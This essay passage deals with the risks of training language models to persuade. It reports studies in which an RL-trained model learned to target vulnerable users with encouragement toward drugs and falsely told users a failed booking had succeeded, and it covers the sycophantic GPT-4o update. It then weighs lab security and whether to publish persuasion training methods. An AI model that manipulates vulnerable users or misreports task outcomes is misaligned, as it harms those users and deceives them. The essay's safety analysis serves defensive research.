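*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) found more extreme behaviour in models trained with reinforcement learning to win approval from simulated users. In one setting, a Llama model with 8 billion weights acted as a therapist. Most users rewarded sensible advice, but some rewarded the model for encouraging them to give in to temptations such as taking drugs. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving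 everyone else appropriate advice. In another setting, the model learned to tell users that their booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed.

The simulated users were deliberately easy to exploit, so the study doesn't show how often this would happen with real people. It does show how a good average can hide harm to a few. If 2% of conversations go badly wrong, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of n transcripts is:

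1 − 0.98ⁿ

If 2% of a model's conversations are manipulative, a reviewer who reads 50 randomly chosen transcripts has a 64% chance of seeing one, and a reviewer who reads 150 has a 95% chance. The reviewer also has to recognise the manipulation. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often rated models that had become manipulative no worse than before training. A lab would therefore do better to examine conversations like those it used in training, and to include simulated vulnerable listeners before it recruits real ones.

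Williams and colleagues tried two ways of preventing the damage. Mixing in safety examples improved the model's scores on safety tests but had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about the booking but learned to talk users out of travelling instead.

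Bad behaviour can also spread beyond the task. El and Zou cite Betley and colleagues (2025), who found that fine-tuning on narrow, unsafe data made models harmful or deceptive on unrelated subjects. They also cite Kaczér and colleagues (2025), whose defences reduced the problem but made the models perform worse. The evidence for persuasion is less direct, because a persuasive conversation isn't necessarily an unsafe example. Imitating such conversations made the Llama models in the Levers study more accurate. But the models that Wei and colleagues trained as prosecutors later invented facts in other roles, so a lab that uses reinforcement learning should expect some bad behaviour to spread.

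The most dependable precaution is to train a separate copy of the model and never build a product from it. Training the copy doesn't change the original's weights, so any dishonesty stays in the copy as long as the lab doesn't train other models on the copy's conversations. Choosing the most persuasive of several replies doesn't change the original's weights either, but the chosen replies may still be less accurate.

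### The flattering version of GPT-4o

A reward based on people's reactions can cause harm when it is used to train an ordinary product. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, trained with such a reward, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

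OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thinks this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. The results of automated tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. It finished the release on a Friday, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

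Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that OpenAI had released a model whose goals were so different from the ones the company wanted. OpenAI's rules for model behaviour discourage flattery, so the case shows that training can override a developer's stated intentions without anyone noticing in time.

Training on users' ratings only partly resembles persuasion training. Both reward a model for its effect on a person, which is a poor guide to whether the reply was honest or good for them. But users' ratings reward a model for agreeing with people, while persuasion training usually rewards it for changing their minds. A model that only flattered people would do badly at persuasion training, though a model might still learn flattery as a tactic, for instance by praising a listener's judgement before disputing their view of congestion charges. OpenAI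 also changed several things at once, so nobody can tell how much of the problem came from the ratings alone.

The numbers OpenAI relied on in the ChatGPT case partly measured whether users liked the model, which the training had encouraged. A lab that trains a copy to persuade will see its persuasion score rise too, but won't be able to tell from the score how the copy achieved it. OpenAI has since said that it will let testers' doubts about behaviour block a release even when the figures look good. The same rule would suit a persuasion study, where someone outside the training team could read transcripts and have the power to stop the study. OpenAI was able to fix ChatGPT by restoring the old version because it ran the model itself.

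### Keeping control of the trained copy

A persuasion project produces more than a set of weights, and a thief or a dishonest employee could use the other parts as well.

| What the lab has | What someone could do with it | Precaution | Limits of the precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trained copy | Run a persuasive chatbot with few safeguards | Isolated computers, few staff, deletion after the tests | Staff who need access can still misuse it before deletion |
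| The reward model | Choose persuasive replies for a different model | The same protection as the copy | Staff may overlook it because it can't hold a conversation |
| The conversation records | Train a new reward model, or learn participants' political views | Remove names, restrict access, set a deletion date | Once they are gone, outsiders can't check the results |

The reward model deserves particular care because it works with models other than the one the lab tested. In the Levers study, the reward model increased the small Llama's persuasiveness more than fine-tuning did, so someone who stole only the reward model could get much of the project's benefit.

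Employees might also reuse the reward model with good intentions. A model that predicts which replies change people's minds would be valuable in a chatbot that sells insurance. OpenAI writes that it is "always experimenting with new signals" for training ChatGPT, and a team under pressure to increase sales might see these predictions as another signal. If the company used the reward model only to select replies, the product's weights would stay the same, so the new use might not trigger a new safety assessment. A written ban on other uses would help, but deleting the reward model is a stronger safeguard because it doesn't depend on future managers honoring the ban.

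A lab can limit misuse by staff by requiring two people to approve each session with the copy and keeping a log that neither can edit, though logs mostly help to catch misuse after it has happened. To guard against theft, Wallace and colleagues withheld the weights of their maliciously fine-tuned models, which prevents public downloads but doesn't show that the weights would be safe from a determined thief. Deleting the copy shortens the time in which it can be stolen, if the lab also deletes the backups. A lab that keeps the conversation records can rebuild the copy to repeat a test, but so can anyone else who obtains the records.

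OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations in 2026, which ran with reduced safeguards, caused harm outside the test. A copy of a model trained to persuade should therefore have no access to email, social media or the open web. If the lab wants to test how well the copy uses sources in its arguments, it can provide a saved collection of documents.

A lab's precautions also protect only its own copy of a persuasive model. El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's online service, which rejected their job because it involved election content. They met no comparable barrier for sales or social media. The Zurich researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on arguments from a forum full of political debate, and they would have needed a company's service to do it because the model's weights were private. Such screening evidently stops only some persuasion training, and a lab that offers fine-tuning could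 use its own persuasion project to find out what gets through.

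## Whether to publish the training methods

A lab that has trained a copy of a model to persuade must decide how much to publish. Reporting only how persuasive the copy became would tell the public most of what it needs to know without giving propagandists the training materials. But if the lab reports that the copy was not very persuasive, outsiders can't judge that result without knowing how hard the lab tried to make it persuasive.

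### What there is to publish

| What a lab could publish | What a misuser gains | What defenders and scientists gain |
|---|---|---|
| The finding that training works, and how well | A reason to try | A warning, and a figure to use in safety margins |
| The general method | Fewer dead ends | Some idea of whether the lab made a serious attempt |
| The code | Weeks of engineering | A way to find mistakes |
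| The conversations, with changes in opinion | Training data that is expensive to collect | A way to study which arguments worked and whether they were honest |
| The reward model | A tool for making other models more persuasive | A way to test whether its scores predict real changes of mind |
| The trained weights | A finished persuader | A copy on which to test safeguards |

A lab could publish its analysis code, which turns survey answers into results, without publishing the training code that produces the persuasive model. Other scientists could still check the lab's calculations, and a propagandist would have little use for the analysis code.

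The conversations are expensive to replace. Hackenburg and colleagues trained their reward model on 56,283 of them. If each took nine minutes, the average in their experiments, paying participants $15 an hour for that many would cost about $127,000. Someone who downloaded them would save that money and months of work.

Publishing the results without the training methods still helps a misuser a little. In the Levers study, selecting among replies worked and imitation hardly did, so anyone who reads that knows which to try first. But policymakers need the same information to decide whether the threat deserves their attention, and it is hard to warn them without also telling everyone else.

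### What the persuasion studies released

The Levers preprint says that all its code and replication materials are public. The version in *Science* specifies that the aggregated data and analysis code are available, but the raw conversations are private to protect the participants. The supplement prints the prompts in full and explains how the researchers chose their training data and trained the models.

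The researchers described their method openly but withheld the data needed to repeat it cheaply. They cite privacy, not misuse, as the reason. Withholding the data might not prevent cheap replication for long, because another team could remove the personal details from a similar dataset and feel free to publish it. The researchers could not have released the reward model, because it was a version of GPT-4o that they had fine-tuned through OpenAI's online service, which doesn't give customers the weights.

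Hackenburg and colleagues warned that their own techniques could let people with limited computing power build highly persuasive systems, and so bypass the safeguards on the largest commercial models.

Singh and colleagues, who created PersuasionBench from pairs of company tweets, planned more explicitly for misuse. They planned to release the tests first and then the data in batches of 20%, while monitoring how persuasive the models submitted for testing became. At first, people would be able to use the data only inside a controlled "sandbox". A use policy would ban fraud, deception and political campaigning. The researchers did not mention the model they trained in their release plan.

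Singh, Singla and colleagues (2024) argued that being able to measure persuasive language makes people more aware of it and helps them develop defences, and that these benefits outweigh the risk of helping others produce it. Their public leaderboard, *Persuasion Arena*, is now online.

Cheng and You had less to withhold because they trained a small model against a simulated listener, using public collections of debates and four graphics chips. They promised a link to their training and evaluation code. In their ethics statement, they acknowledge that others could misuse the techniques for manipulation or political influence, and they stress that their framework concerns persuasion through truthful information. That focus wouldn't stop someone else from rewarding a model for lying.

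All three teams disclosed their general methods, so a lab that repeats one of them on a newer model would protect very little by refusing to say which one. Secrecy would matter more for an unpublished improvement or a large new collection of conversations.

### Why publish at all

Scientists usually publish methods so that others can replicate their results, and persuasion research needs replication. In the Levers study, the prompt that worked best on average told models to concentrate on facts. In later experiments with seven newer models, the effect of such prompts depended heavily on the model. The Levers prompts are public, so anyone can run them on both sets of models to find out whether the models or the wording made the difference.

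Openness also lets people check what researchers and companies claim. The Levers paper gives enough detail to show that the press release overstated how much fine-tuning improved the small Llama. Readers who see this are less likely to overestimate what a propagandist could do with a laptop.

A less familiar argument for publishing concerns power. Hackenburg and colleagues worry that powerful groups with privileged access to persuasive post-training could gain a substantial advantage in shaping public opinion. If the leading labs keep the techniques to themselves, they are among those groups. Publishing reduces their advantage by making more people persuasive, which has both benefits and drawbacks for the audiences those people address.

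Defenders might also use what a lab publishes. Cheng and You suggest training classifiers, models that sort text into categories, to detect and block tactics such as appeals to fear. A classifier that recognises trained persuaders would need examples of their writing. The lab could publish the model's messages but leave out the participants' messages and the figures for how far each person's opinion moved. This would protect the participants' privacy and withhold the information a reward model learns from. Someone could still misuse the published messages by training a model to imitate them, but in the Levers study imitation added almost nothing to persuasiveness.

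### When publication helps attackers more

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe ask when publishing AI research helps people misuse it more than it helps others prevent the misuse. The answer depends partly on whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can apply it. The same questions apply to defenders, who also need to find a solution that works and get it to everyone at risk.

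Shevlane and Dafoe mainly compare AI research with computer security, where researchers often publish software flaws. The manufacturer can then send a fix to millions of machines, so publication often helps defenders more than attackers. They caution against assuming the same for AI. A weakness in people or institutions may have no fix, or the fix may take years to spread.

That warning applies rather well to persuasion, because no software update can make voters harder to mislead. Correcting false claims helps, but people can do that without knowing how the model that made them was trained. The detailed training method is therefore more useful to attackers than to most defenders, while the finding is useful to both.

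Attackers also differ in skill. A state agency with its own machine-learning team could work out how to select among replies without reading a paper. A small fraud ring might not be able to, but it could run finished code. Publishing code therefore helps unskilled groups more than skilled ones, while publishing an original improvement helps skilled groups more.

In a 2024 exchange on an AI safety forum, one commenter worried that any work on measuring persuasion contributed directly to a dangerous capability. The developer of the test they were discussing replied that without measurement, people would see persuasive systems improve but not know why or how. A test that detects persuasion could also be used defensively, for example to put a warning on a manipulative email. The developer agreed, though, that it might be right to show improvements only to safety organisations.

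The commenter's worry applies much more to some tests than to others. A developer can train a model against an automatic scorer, but a study that needs hundreds of new volunteers for each measurement is a poor training tool. In PersuasionArena, for example, Singh and colleagues judge messages with a model they trained on their whole dataset to predict which posts people like. Anyone who could query that model freely could use it as a reward model for social media posts. They plan to release the arena before the data, but a lab with a good automatic scorer for political conversations should probably treat the scorer as more dangerous than the data.

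### What GPT-2's staged release achieved

In a staged release, a developer publishes a model or dataset in steps and watches for harm between them. OpenAI tried this in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, which is tiny by current standards. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to generate fake news, impersonate others and automate abuse, so it released only a much smaller version in February. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

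The delay gave outside researchers nine months to study the smaller versions and work on detecting machine-written text. But in August two recent graduates of Brown University released their own model, about the same size as the full version and trained with roughly $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI had withheld the weights, but its description of the method was enough for people with modest resources to build a similar model.

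When OpenAI released the full model, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. This could mean that caution worked or that there was little to fear, and we can't tell which from this case. It suggests that staged release gives a developer months of extra time, so the developer should know what it hopes to do with them.

Releasing only a fifth of PersuasionBench's 1.57 million pairs may do little to prevent misuse, because those 314,000 pairs may already be enough to train a persuasive model. The team also planned to look for danger in the scores of models that people submitted, but a propagandist has no reason to submit one. The sandbox is a better precaution because it restricts what people can do with the data before any harm occurs.

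### How much danger publication adds

Many organisations could train a model to persuade without help from a lab. Advertisers, political parties and online shops record which messages lead people to click, donate or buy. Singh and colleagues worked with a large company whose marketers had run more than 1,000 advertisements in about a year, on a budget of over $10 million. The amount spent on an advertisement had no significant correlation with its performance. The company therefore had the data to train a model and a good commercial reason to do so.

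Plenty of material is also public. *Resources for Persuasion Research*, a guide on the website of one of PersuasionBench's creators, lists datasets, simulation environments and trained models. But these sources have gaps. Clicks and likes don't reliably show whether someone changed their mind, and Singh and colleagues could collect new tweets through Twitter's data service only until January 2023. A large public dataset of conversations that recorded people's opinions before and after would add more than another collection of popular posts.

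Evidence from real influence operations suggests that persuasiveness is often not what limits them. OpenAI's June 2025 threat report described covert operations linked to China, Russia and Iran that used ChatGPT to write posts and comments, most of which attracted little attention from real people. The same year, Anthropic reported that a commercial operator had used Claude to run more than 100 fake accounts for several clients. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their posts went viral.

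In *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues studied a state-backed propaganda site before and after it began using AI. With AI, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and its articles remained about as persuasive as before. AI seems to have helped mainly by making propaganda cheaper to produce.

Companies' threat reports cover operations caught on their own services, so they may miss the more skilful ones and anyone who runs an open-weight model privately. Most of the reported operations spread posts and comments and did not try to hold long conversations like those in the Levers study, so they provide little evidence of what a good conversational persuader could do with a willing audience. Hackenburg and colleagues also see attention as a bottleneck, because it is unclear how many people would choose to have a long, demanding political discussion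 with a chatbot.

For a campaign, a gain in persuasiveness is worth about as much as an equal percentage gain in reach:

| People who talk to the chatbot | Extra listeners a 6% gain is worth | Extra listeners a 51% gain is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 30 | 255 |
| 10,000 | 600 | 5,100 |
| 1,000,000 | 60,000 | 510,000 |

Selection produced these gains for both frontier models and the small Llama. Better training would do very little for a propaganda operation that nobody reads, but it could greatly help a political party with a large mailing list or a company whose chatbot already has millions of users. Some of the biggest beneficiaries of a published method might therefore be legal businesses, which a threat report about covert propaganda wouldn't cover.

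Publishing a method adds even less danger if many of these groups would have discovered it anyway. Reporting the result of using a known technique on a new model probably adds little. Releasing a reward model that works well on frontier models would add much more, since no public equivalent seems to exist.

### The cryptography precedent

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They will not publish their methods, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026). They have also restricted access to the research, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for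 new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026).

VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the government had asked the labs to pause this work, and that intelligence officials feared China could steal it. This stayed secret for months before the public warning.

In July, by contrast, Anthropic had published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which described attacks on HAWK, a proposed system for digital signatures, and on a weakened form of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use. The company seems willing to publish an attack when nobody depends on the system it breaks.

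A lab that gets an alarming result on persuasion could copy part of the December approach by announcing the danger and its approximate size, telling people what to do, and withholding the method. But the comparison fails in several ways.

The most important difference is that vulnerable cryptography can be replaced. Newer "post-quantum" standards use different mathematics, and both companies plan to move their own systems to them in the first half of 2027. Secrecy gives everyone else time to do the same. A lab that withheld a persuasion method would also gain time, but people have no replacement for human judgement to switch to.

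Success in cryptography is also easier to prove than success in persuasion. According to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), when a complete attack runs in a few hours, its discoverers can share the code and let anyone check that it recovers the keys. They could also keep the code secret and prove that the attack works by recovering a key that a sceptic had chosen. Checking a persuasion result takes hundreds of volunteers, some of whom may leave with false beliefs.

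Following the precedent also means trusting the government with the information. Governments need secure communications, although their intelligence agencies want to read other people's. They also run information campaigns, and an official might see a method for changing citizens' minds as an opportunity. A lab should therefore report to a safety institute or regulator with no role in political communication, and to more than one if it can.

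### Arrangements between secrecy and openness

When a lab publishes its results without its training methods, a high result tells readers more than a low one. If the lab measures an effect of 25 points on a large group of people, the model can evidently be that persuasive, however it was trained. If the effect is only 9 points, the model may be hard to make more persuasive or the lab may have trained it poorly, and readers can't tell which without knowing the method.

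This suggests that labs should be more willing to publish a training method that failed to make a model more persuasive than one that succeeded. Publishing a failed method is fairly safe, and less dangerous than publishing a successful one. Outsiders also need the failed method more, because they use it to judge the lab's claim that the model is safe. A skilled reader might still repair a failed method, and a lab that withheld a method would reveal that it had worked. But the rule would help with the common problem that companies tend to give the fewest details when they declare a model safe.

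Vetted access lets chosen people use something the lab does not release to everyone. In September 2026, OpenAI said it would at first limit Astra's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Many cybersecurity experts work for organisations that need to defend their own systems. But many persuasion experts work in advertising or for political campaigns, so the people best able to test a persuasive copy often have the most to gain from keeping it. A lab could let academics question the copy through a monitored connection, without giving them its weights or the reward model.

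A lab can also publish only a summary and give the full method to a regulator or an independent body, which could then judge whether the training was a serious attempt. The lab could set a date for reviewing the secrecy, or a condition for ending it. For example, it could agree to publish the method once ordinary open-weight models were as persuasive as its trained copy, because keeping it secret would then protect very little.

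The strongest check is to let outside evaluators do their own training. Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reports that the two companies have already tested each other's publicly available models for problems their own tests may have missed. For persuasion, an evaluator would also need permission to fine-tune the model on the company's computers. The evaluator's copy would need the same security as the company's own, and both teams would have to delete their copies afterwards.

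Having the evaluator do its own training costs more than having it read the lab's report, and it exposes a second group of volunteers to a persuasive model. But the evaluator doesn't have to trust that the lab tried hard enough to make its model persuasive. If the lab's training produced an effect of 13 points and the evaluator's produced 15, the lab should base its safety margin on 15. Neither team would need to publish its method.
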